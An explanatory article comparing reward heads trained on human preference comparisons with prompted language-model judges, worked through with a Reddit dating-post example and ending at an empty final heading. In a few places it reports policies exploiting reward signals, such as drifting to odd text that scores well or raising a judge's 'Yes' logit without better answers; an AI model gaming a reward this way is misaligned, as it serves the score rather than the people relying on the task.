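# Getting a reward signal: prompting an instruction-tuned judge versus training a reward head on human feedback

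## What is a reward model, and what are the two ways to get one?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers of language models use these scores mostly for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When no simple program can tell a good answer from a bad one, developers usually get a reward model in one of two ways. They can collect thousands of human judgments about which of two answers is better, then use them to train a small output layer (the reward head) that turns a language model's internal representation of an answer into a number. Or they can prompt a language model that already follows instructions to judge the answer, without training it further.

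### Why open-ended tasks need a learned score

A short program can score some tasks, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats training on such "verifiable rewards" as a separate stage from training on preferences. A summary, a letter or a piece of advice has no such check. Researchers long scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference summary, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, note that it tracks human judgement poorly. Training a model to imitate human-written summaries has a different weakness, which is that the usual objective does not distinguish inventing a fact from picking one synonym over another.

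*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) called it prohibitively expensive to have people score every answer when a system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In the text experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), each training run drew two million answers from the model, while people supplied between 5,000 and 60,000 comparisons, depending on the task. A reward model fitted to those comparisons scored all two million answers.

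### A forum post and two summaries

Stiennon and colleagues worked with posts from Reddit, where users often add a one-line summary labeled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips because he is nervous about his first ever date, which is the next day. He met the girl at a festival a few days earlier, and they will cycle half an hour to the beach, where it will be too cool to swim.

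Here are two summaries of it, both from language models, in paraphrase:

- Summary A: he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring and what to do.
- Summary B: he is going on his first ever date, cycling to the beach, and would like tips because he is nervous and excited.

The standard in that project was how faithfully a summary of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) conveys the post to someone who will never see it. By that standard B looks better, since A leaves out that this is a first date, which is the reason for the post. But B leaves out how recently they met, and a careful reader could weigh that omission differently, so counting words isn't enough to decide which summary is better.

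A preference pair, the basic unit of human feedback, consists of the post, the two summaries and a label marking the better summary. Researchers ask for comparisons because people find them easier to give than scores. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when giving absolute scores.

### What is inside the language model

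Both kinds of scorer start from a language model. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token of a text. In an example from Lambert, a large base model is given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies the name, then continues with fragments of web text about gambling law and plant breeding. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on examples of requests and good replies. Given the same sentence, a model with this and other later training names the president, adds the dates of office and stops. A prompted judge needs to be an instruction-tuned model because it has to follow the instruction to judge.

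A language model computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, at each layer for every token it processes. Some papers call these vectors embeddings. The last layer's vector for the last token draws on all the text before it, and the model normally converts this vector into probabilities for the next token. A reward head converts the same vector into a single number instead.

### The training loop

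The policy is the language model being trained, which here writes summaries. In each round of the training loop, the software draws a post from a dataset, the policy writes a summary, and the reward model takes both and returns a single score for the whole summary. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make the summary's tokens more likely if it scored higher than expected and less likely if it scored lower. Each round usually processes many posts at once.

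Left alone, this loop tends to push the policy towards strange text that happens to score well. The standard remedy is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With *x* for the post and *y* for the summary, the reward that the algorithm maximises is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where *r* is the reward model's score, π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the policy gives to the summary, π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A summary that the policy now produces far more readily than the starting model did must earn a higher score to be worth it. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the common name "KL penalty".

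Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. In some experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers judged only the style of a passage, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

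A reward model is also useful without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N summaries of the same post, and the software keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

### Two ways to score the summary

The loop works the same way wherever *r* comes from. To get it from human feedback, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries, added a linear layer with one output, and trained the result on human comparisons until the preferred summary in a pair tended to get the higher score. The training rule assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one summary depends only on the difference between the two scores. The scores have no natural zero, so the team shifted them to make the human-written summaries in the dataset average zero. A score of 1 for summary B would then mean only that it scored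 above the average human-written summary.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) scored the same sort of Reddit summary without such training. They gave an instruction-tuned model directions for rating, asked it for a score from 1 to 10, and combined the probabilities of the ten possible scores into one reward. In *ZYN*, Gallego (2023) used a simpler prompt, a yes-or-no question about the text. For the beach post, the question might be "Does this summary convey the post faithfully?", and the reward would come from how probable "Yes" is relative to "No". You can change the standard by rewriting the question, but you can't edit a reward head's standard as directly because it comes from the labels.

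### Three choices that are easy to run together

Building a reward model involves three separate decisions: who supplies the labels, how the model produces a score, and which weights the training changes. It is therefore misleading to reduce the options to human versus AI feedback, or to trained versus untrained scorers. The table classifies five common arrangements by these decisions.

| Arrangement | Source of labels | Read-out | Weights trained |
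|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | None | A verdict token, or written reasoning and then a verdict | None |
| Reward head on frozen hidden states | Usually people | A number from the head | The head only |
| Fully fine-tuned reward model | Usually people | A number from the head | The head and the model beneath it |
| Canonical RLAIF | A prompted judge | A number from the head | Usually the head and the model beneath it |
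| Trained judge | People or a model | A verdict in text, often after written reasoning | Usually the whole model |

The two-way split fails because some methods combine a prompted judge with a trained reward head. In canonical RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a judge model compares summaries A and B, its verdict becomes the label on the pair, and developers train an ordinary reward head on many such labels. The head's standard therefore comes from a prompt. Lee and colleagues describe this training as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. They contrast it with direct RLAIF, which uses the judge's own score as the reward, without a second model. A single reward model can also mix label sources. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained one scorer on a model's labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

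Of these arrangements, the trained judge has the most confusing name. It gives its verdict as text, like a prompted judge, but it has been fine-tuned for judging. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several examples, including JudgeLM, PandaLM, Prometheus and Auto-J. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) group such models with prompted general models under the heading "generative". The heading refers only to how the verdict is read out, so a model listed there may or may not have been trained to judge. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, separates prompted judges from fine-tuned ones.

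*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) distinguishes pointwise scoring, which rates one answer alone, from pairwise scoring, which compares two. A standard reward head is pointwise, even though its training data come in pairs. A judge can work either way, depending on the prompt, but a pairwise verdict must be converted before the loop above can use it.

"None" in the table's first row means that nobody collected labels to build this scorer. The judge may still depend on human labels that someone else collected, because many instruction-tuned models have already been trained on human preferences. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, offer this training as the reason models such as GPT-4 agree with people as well as they do. Such training is probably not strictly required, though, since the judges that Lee and colleagues used had instruction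 tuning but no reinforcement learning.

These distinctions affect what an experiment can show. When Lee and colleagues compare reward models trained on human labels with those trained on AI labels, they start both from the same small model, so only the source of the labels differs. In another comparison, they keep the same small judge and test sending its scores directly to the policy instead of through a trained reward model. Comparing a prompted GPT-4 with a small reward model trained on human labels changes the labels, read-out, training and model size at once. The result may still help someone choose between those two products, but it can't show which of the differences mattered.

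### What "from scratch" means

A reward head starts from random weights, but the model beneath it is pretrained and holds nearly all of the parameters. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and hidden states of 1,280 numbers. A linear head on those hidden states needs one weight for each number, so only about one parameter in 600,000 started at random. In runs where they kept collecting labels, they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time putting a new random head on the same pretrained model and training for one pass through the labels gathered so far.

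This is why a few thousand comparisons can be enough to train a reward head. The model has already learned English, what a date is, and that nervousness matters to a request for advice, so the labels only have to teach it which features should raise the score. A prompted judge also relies on pretraining, but it uses a prompt instead of labels to select those features.

Training a reward head can also change the language model underneath it. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both trained the language model along with the head on comparisons. Another option is to freeze the language model and fit only the final linear layer, which is then a kind of probe, a small predictor that reads information out of an unchanged model. This takes much less compute, but the probe can use only what a linear layer can extract from the existing hidden states. According to Lambert, the default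 in open-source tools is a language model with a small linear head attached. Papers that mention a "reward head" often mean this whole model, with every weight trainable.

### From 2017 to 2023

Reward models trained on human comparisons were used in games and robotics before they were used for language. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips, one or two seconds long, of agents playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots, and trained a reward function on the answers. The agents needed feedback on less than 1% of their interactions, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human time. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models in 2019, Stiennon and colleagues scaled it up for summaries in 2020, and OpenAI's InstructGPT made it part of a standard recipe for assistants in 2022. In December of that year Bai and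 colleagues replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a model's labels, but still trained a reward model on them. Soon afterwards, researchers began using a prompted model's output directly as the reward. Early in 2023 Kwon, Xie and colleagues, in *Reward Design with Language Models*, prompted GPT-3 with a description or a few examples of what a user wanted and used its replies as the reward for agents in simple games and negotiations. That June Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of "LLM-as-a-judge", for evaluating chatbots rather than training them. In August Gallego used a prompted judge's score directly as the reward for training a language model. Lee and colleagues first released their paper in September and added direct RLAIF in a later revision.

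## How is a reward head trained on human preferences?

The two summaries of the beach post are enough to show how one labeller's choice changes the weights as a reward head learns.

### From a choice to a loss

To collect comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from the current policy, the model it started from, the human-written summaries in the dataset and several baselines. Labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. They then marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better than the other, but the training loss used only which summary they preferred.

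Suppose a labeller picks summary B. The language model reads the post followed by summary B and computes a hidden state *h* for the last token, then does the same for the post followed by summary A. The reward head is a list of weights *w*, as long as the hidden state (4,096 numbers in the larger of the team's two main models). The score is the weighted sum

$$r = w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d$$

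Say the current weights give B a score of 1.2 and A a score of 0.4. To learn from the label, the optimiser needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 and long used to rank sports teams from the results of matches, gives each competitor a positive strength *u* and sets the chance that one beats another to its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as *e* to the power *r* turns this into a function of the score difference:

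$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_A}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B-r_A)}} = \sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

where σ is the logistic function. The best weights are those under which the choices people actually made are most probable. Multiplying thousands of probabilities is awkward, so the optimiser adds up their logarithms instead, with a minus sign so that lower is better. Each pair then contributes

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$$

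In the example, the score difference is 0.8, the probability of the labeller's choice is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. The gradient weight, which scales this pair's effect on the scores, is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. For a linear head, one training step adds a small multiple of 0.31 × (*h*<sub>B</sub> − *h*<sub>A</sub>) to *w*, which increases the entries of *w* where *h*<sub>B</sub> is larger than *h*<sub>A</sub>.

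If the labeller had picked A, the loss would have been 1.17 and the gradient weight 0.69. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore changes the model's weights more than one that confirms them, even if the label is a mistake. A pair has almost no effect when the model already scores the preferred response much higher. At a gap of 5, the gradient weight is below 0.01.

### Why one comparison per answer can be enough

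The Bradley–Terry model suits tournaments, where each competitor plays many times. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with reward modelling. A public chatbot arena ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. In preference data, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

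The method works anyway because it estimates one set of weights for all answers rather than a separate score for each. A label on the beach post therefore also changes the scores of summaries that nobody has compared. Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model this way in 1973, predicting a competitor's strength from measured features. With a linear head, the score difference is *w* · (*h*<sub>B</sub> − *h*<sub>A</sub>), so training is logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states.

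### Scores have no common zero

If the score of every summary of the beach post rose by 3 and the scores for all other posts stayed the same, the differences between the beach post's scores would not change, so neither would the probabilities, the loss or the gradients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general result as a proposition: preference data cannot distinguish two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt.

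With a linear head, any part of the hidden state that reflects only the post is the same for both summaries, so it cancels when their scores are subtracted. The preference loss therefore never adjusts the weights on that part, and they keep their random starting values unless something else changes them. These weights add the same amount to the score of every summary of a post, but that amount can differ between posts, so a summary that scores 2 on one post is not necessarily better than a summary that scores 1 on another.

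In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) added a constant to the scores so that human-written answers averaged zero, as Stiennon and colleagues had. But adding the same constant to every score doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that their strongest Bradley–Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard benchmark, and they advise comparing scores only between answers to the same prompt.

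The offset doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, which compares answers to the same prompt. It also cancels out in reinforcement learning if the algorithm scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, as one of the methods used by Wang and colleagues does with four answers at a time. But a fixed threshold, such as keeping every training example that scores above 1, would favour some prompts because of their offsets. Sun, Shen and Ton argue for collecting comparisons between answers to different prompts, which would fix the offsets relative to one another. Labellers would then have to judge whether a summary of one post is better than a summary of another, which is probably harder than comparing two summaries of the same post.

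### Training the head alone or the whole model

If the language model is frozen, developers can compute each hidden state once, store it and fit only *w*. The loss is then convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. If there are fewer pairs than numbers in the hidden state, the head can usually fit every training label perfectly by growing its weights without limit, so training needs a penalty on their size.

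Mentioning a first date matters in a summary of the beach post but would be an error in most other summaries. A linear head on a frozen model can reward it correctly only if the model already represents something like "covers the main point of the post" in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Pretraining on next-token prediction doesn't guarantee this. Fine-tuning the whole model uses the same loss, but the gradient also passes through the head and updates the layers below. These updates change the hidden states until they separate the answers people prefer from the rest, but they also make the optimization problem non-convex.

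Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness in *Reusing Embeddings*. Their heads on frozen hidden states were small neural networks and boosted decision trees, which can combine features in ways a linear head can't. With 10,000 training examples, the trees took 8 seconds to train on a CPU and the network took 28. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B, a two-billion-parameter model, took 79 minutes on a GPU, even with a method that trains only a small set of added weights.

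The labels came from a reference evaluator rather than people, so the team could vary the number of labeled pairs from 500 to 10,000 and the error rate from about 5% to 45%. The heads on frozen hidden states beat a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 in every condition. They matched or beat the fine-tuned Gemma when labels were few or very noisy, and matched it on harmlessness throughout. On helpfulness, Gemma overtook them as the labels became more numerous and more accurate. This fits the idea that some qualities are easier to read from a frozen model than others, and that fine-tuning is worthwhile when the labels are good. Because the errors were simulated, we can't tell from this experiment when fine-tuning becomes the better choice with human labels.

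In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) still describe training the language model and a linear head together as the standard design. They add that a large model trained this way can fit noise in the labels or learn shortcuts, such as favouring long answers. Developers commonly make only one pass through the data to limit this. The order of the data and the head's starting weights also affect accuracy, so Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model with between 3 and 10 random seeds and kept the best.

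### How many labels it takes

The table lists four projects that trained the language model and the head together. Their counts aren't directly comparable, because ranking nine answers gives far more information than choosing between two.

| Project | What people did | Amount of data | Size of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Picked the best of four answers | 5,000 choices for style, up to 60,000 for summaries | 774 million parameters |
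| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Picked the better of two | 64,832 comparisons | 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Ranked four to nine answers | 33,000 prompts | 6 billion |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Picked the better of two and said by how much | 7,118 pairs after filtering | 70 billion |

Ziegler and colleagues extended the same loss to four options by dividing the exponential of the winner's score by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. Showing four answers at once let labellers compare more answers for each prompt they read. For happy or vividly descriptive prose, 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000. Summaries seemed to need more, but the evidence was noisy. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with 60,000 labels to the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

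Ouyang and colleagues got more pairs from each prompt by asking for rankings. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so their 33,000 prompts yielded at least about 200,000 pairs. When they shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs and the model trained on it each time. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. This also saved compute, since the model ran only once per answer. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

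Stiennon and colleagues measured how a reward model's accuracy changes with its size and the amount of training data. They trained seven sizes of model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%. At those rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds about 3%, while going from the smallest model to the largest adds about 11%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was nearly as accurate as a single human labeller. These results cover only one task and models from 2020, so they are a poor guide to how much a much larger model would gain from more labels today.

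### Disagreement between labellers

People often disagree about which answer is better. In the data that Stiennon and colleagues used for training, two labellers picked the same summary 72% of the time, when chance would give 50%. On one subset, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with their labellers 77% of the time. Agreement among researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Ouyang and colleagues found 73% agreement among the labellers who produced their training data and 77% among a separate group of labellers. Ziegler and colleagues found lower agreement using four-way choices, where chance gives 25%. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries.

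The Bradley–Terry model treats such disagreement as noise. As Sun, Shen and Ton explain, it assumes that each answer has a true value, that each person sees this value with some personal bias, and that people pick whichever answer looks better to them. If the difference between a person's biases on the two answers follows a logistic distribution, the share of people who pick B is σ(*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>). The 0.69 in the example is therefore a prediction that 69% of labellers would choose B.

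Noise in the labels limits how low the loss can go. If 70% of people would choose B, the best possible score gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and the average loss is still 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives both summaries the same score. Noise also limits accuracy, by an amount that depends on both the agreement rate and how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If 84% of labellers favour the same answer on every pair, two labellers picked at random will agree 73% of the time, but a model that always picks the majority answer will match 84% of labels. If labellers instead all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, 73% agreement means that no model can match more than 73% of labels. The InstructGPT reward models matched 72.4% of the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other labellers. Depending on how the disagreement was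 spread, they may have been at the limit or more than ten points below it.

Asking several people about the same pair reduces noise in the labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. They still usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. Removing labels that looked unreliable generally made the reward model worse. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but keeping them was better than dropping them, and excluding workers with poor agreement didn't help.

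Some disagreement between labellers reflects real differences in preference. If half of them want short summaries and half want detailed ones, the model will learn to score the two equally, though nobody is indifferent. Errors that labellers share also don't average out. The labellers hired by Ziegler and colleagues preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the post, perhaps because copying is quick to check. The trained policy learned to copy, and labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers took this as evidence that the labellers were not judging quality as the researchers had intended. More labels of the same kind would only have taught the reward model to match the labellers' preferences more precisely.

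### Ratings, strength of preference and smaller datasets

Another way to train a head is regression. People rate each answer separately, and the head learns to predict the rating by minimising the squared error. Its scores then have a fixed meaning, such as 4 for perfectly helpful and 0 for not helpful, so they can be compared across prompts. But ratings are coarse. In the data collected by Wang and colleagues, annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness rating.

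The team collected ratings and preferences for the same answers, which allowed the first comparison of the two methods on matched data. Annotators said whether the better answer was slightly better, better or much better, and the team numbered these strengths *m* = 1, 2 and 3. They tried three losses:

- The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss ignores *m*.
- A margin loss, −log σ(*r*<sub>winner</sub> − *r*<sub>loser</sub> − *m*), asks for a wider gap when the preference is stronger.
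- A scaled loss, −*m* log σ(*r*<sub>winner</sub> − *r*<sub>loser</sub>), counts a strong preference two or three times.

If annotators had called summary B "better" (*m* = 2), the margin loss would be 1.46 with a gradient weight of 0.77, and the scaled loss would be 0.74 with a gradient weight of 0.62. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 preference pairs, models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, compared with 92.7 for the scaled loss and 93.0 for regression on helpfulness. The last two scores are too close to rank, and the team concluded that the choice of method matters less than using all the information in the labels. Training with regression first and then with the scaled loss reached 93.7, and extrapolating the weight change between those two stages gave 94.1, the top score in October 2024. None of these variants has become standard. Lambert notes that Meta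 used a margin loss for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3, after its benefit shrank with scale.

Wang and colleagues used far fewer pairs than the earlier projects and filtered them heavily. Three to five people judged most pairs. The team averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where those three were still far apart, and dropped another 22% whose average rounded to no preference. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of that rise is automatic, since the team removed the judgements that disagreed. The result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that filtering hurts, because Stiennon and colleagues mostly had one label per pair and had to guess which were wrong, while Wang's team could compare several judgements of the same pair and see directly where people differed.

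There is better evidence that careful labels can make up for a small dataset. HH-RLHF, an open dataset Anthropic released in 2022, has more than 160,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues report that reward models built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and trained on HH-RLHF scored no more than 60% on RewardBench's hardest chat questions, where guessing gives 50%. The same base model scored more than 80% when trained on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 prompts, each with two answers rated by several people.

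In early tests by the same team, a reward head did better on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 than on the base version, so how well a head learns from new human labels may also depend on how its language model was tuned beforehand.

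## How does a prompted model produce a reward without any training?

A language model answers a question by giving every possible next token a probability. A prompted judge's reward comes from those probabilities, or from the verdict they produce. Developers usually ask the judge for a yes or no, a rating, or a choice between two answers. They can also have it write out its reasoning first, which changes what the probabilities mean because they then depend on that reasoning.

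### A yes-or-no question

Gallego gives the judge a text, then a question, then the word "Response:", so that the next token is the verdict. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Gallego takes the logits *v* of "Yes" and "No", ignores the rest, and turns the two into a probability:

$$p = \frac{e^{v_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{v_{\text{Yes}}}+e^{v_{\text{No}}}} = \sigma(v_{\text{Yes}}-v_{\text{No}})$$

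Suppose the judge reads the beach post, summary B and the question "Does this summary convey the post faithfully?", and gives "Yes" a logit of 2.0 and "No" a logit of 0.5. The reward is the probability of "Yes" when only these two answers are counted, *p* = e² / (e² + e⁰·⁵) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to the words "Yes" and "No" instead of two summaries. The reward can also be the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which equal the difference between the two logits, here 1.5.

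The reward has to include the "No" logit. When Gallego used the "Yes" logit alone, training collapsed early, because raising the "Yes" logit also raised the logits of related tokens such as "No". If both logits in the example rose by 3, the "Yes" logit would go from 2.0 to 5.0 while the probability of "Yes" stayed at 0.82. The policy could then earn more reward without getting a better verdict.

Probabilities and log-odds rank answers identically but space them differently. Log-odds of 4 and 6 correspond to probabilities of 0.982 and 0.998, so a reward based on probability rises little when an answer that already scores highly improves. Log-odds keep the full gap but have no upper limit. A third version shifts and stretches the probability so that rewards centre on zero. Gallego treats the choice as a setting to tune for each task.

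A reward can also be a weighted average of the answers to several questions, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit the wording of any one of them. Gallego did this when training two small models to continue film reviews from their first two words. The judge, Flan-T5-large, answered two equally weighted questions about whether the review was positive and whether the text was too repetitive. For the second question, "No" earned the reward. A sentiment classifier not used in training then scored the reviews.

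| Policy | Judge's probability of "positive" | Average over both questions | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, before training | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2, after | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, before | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, after | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The averages imply that the probability of "not too repetitive" also rose, from about 0.55 to 0.67 for GPT-2 and 0.70 for GPT-Neo. The classifier's scores are good evidence that the policies learned to write positive text, not just text that this judge rates as positive. But sentiment is easy to judge, the evaluation used only 64 prompts, and neither scorer measured whether the reviews were good. Gallego also steered models towards other attributes by changing the question.

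### The same calculation as a reward head

A token's logit is itself a weighted sum of the last hidden state *h*. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of weights, its output vector *u*, and its logit is *u* · *h*. Subtracting one logit from the other gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = u_{\text{Yes}} \cdot h - u_{\text{No}} \cdot h = (u_{\text{Yes}}-u_{\text{No}}) \cdot h$$

A linear reward head computes *w* · *h*. A yes-or-no judge is therefore a linear reward head with weights *u*<sub>Yes</sub> − *u*<sub>No</sub>, which the model's earlier training has already set.

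Changing the question in the prompt changes the hidden state *h* in this product, because the model computes *h* after processing the question. It doesn't change *w*, the direction along which the state is read. Training a head on a frozen model changes only *w*, and fine-tuning the whole model changes both. Because prompting leaves *w* fixed, the question has to move *h* towards "Yes" or "No" according to how good the answer is, which is why a judge needs instruction tuning.

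The fixed weights give the judge's score a natural zero, where "Yes" and "No" are equally likely. A head trained on preferences has no such zero, so a judge's scores are in principle easier to compare across prompts. The judge may still lean towards "Yes" on some posts for reasons unrelated to the summary.

A direction that separates two words isn't necessarily the best one for separating good answers from bad. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) tested a similar idea on maths problems with known answers. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved the problems and then judged their own solutions. The researchers compared the judge's probability of "YES" with a probe trained on solutions labelled right or wrong. The probe read the model's internal activations at the same point in the same prompt.

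They then measured how many of the wrong answers each score would catch if someone reviewed only the lowest-scoring 5%. The probe caught more in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points (median 7.4). It read activations from inside the model's layers instead of the final hidden state, so the gain doesn't come purely from a better direction. Probes trained on one dataset also did worse on the other. The verdict token seems to leave out useful information that the judge has computed, but extracting that information required labels from the same task.

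### A rating from 1 to 10

Lee and colleagues tell the model that it is an expert rater of summaries and that 1 is awful and 10 is perfect. The prompt then gives the post and the summary and ends with "SCORE:". The software reads the probability of each score, rescales the ten probabilities to add up to 1, and averages the scores using those probabilities as weights:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i)$$

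It then rescales *s* to run from −1 to 1.

Suppose the judge gives summary B a 6 with probability 0.2, a 7 with probability 0.5 and an 8 with probability 0.3. For summary A, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The most likely score is 7 for both, so a judge that reported only its most likely score would rate them equally. The weighted averages are 7.1 for B and 6.7 for A, or about 0.36 and 0.27 after rescaling.

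Such ties are common. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested three ordinary instruction-tuned models and one trained judge, Prometheus 2, on rating answers from 1 to 9. On RewardBench, the most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The weighted average still picked the labelled winner in 72% of GPT-4o's tied pairs and 69% of Llama's. Over the whole benchmark, it raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama. On a scale from 1 to 99, the most likely scores still tied in 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama.

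Across all the settings they tried, including both comparisons and ratings, the average beat the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that using the whole distribution usually works better, and that no single score range was best for every judge and dataset.

These methods need token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. A workaround is to sample several ratings and average them. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) does this with 20 ratings per answer.

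### A comparison in both orders

To compare two summaries, Lee and colleagues number them 1 and 2 and end the prompt with "Preferred Summary=". The model's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2", rescaled to add up to 1, give a preference such as 0.6 to 0.4.

The order of the summaries can change the verdict. The team showed each pair to three sizes of PaLM 2 twice, swapping the order the second time. A judge that went only by content would pick the same summary both times, so the position it picked would change. The largest model picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, the middle one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. In those cases, the largest model picked the first position 94% of the time, while the middle and smallest models picked the second 91% and 99% of the time.

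Lee and colleagues deal with this by averaging the preferences from the two orders. To see what averaging can fix, suppose the judge's log-odds for summary B are *d* on merit, plus *b* when B is in the favoured position and minus *b* when it is not. The averaged preference is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(d+b)+\sigma(d-b)\right]$$

which is above one half exactly when *d* is above zero. Under this simple model, averaging always recovers the right winner, but it shrinks the margin. With *d* = 0.5 and no bias, the preference for B would be 0.62. With *b* = 3, it is 0.52.

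### Canonical and direct RLAIF

A preference between two summaries is not yet a reward for either one. In canonical RLAIF, the judge's preferences become labels for training a reward head. If the judge prefers B with probability *q*, the loss for the pair is

$$L = -q \log \sigma(r_B-r_A) - (1-q)\log \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

With *q* = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps falling as the score gap grows. With a less certain label, such as *q* = 0.6, the loss is lowest when the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training therefore moves the differences between the head's scores toward the judge's log-odds.

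Lee and colleagues point out that a trained reward head can go "stale". It usually learns from answers that the starting policy wrote, and the policy's new answers look less and less like those as training continues. Developers can label fresh answers and retrain the head from time to time, but this is slow. Direct RLAIF has no head to retrain, because the judge's rescaled 1-to-10 rating is the reward. The judge therefore has to rate every answer throughout training, whereas the canonical method runs it only to label pairs.

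### How much the prompt matters

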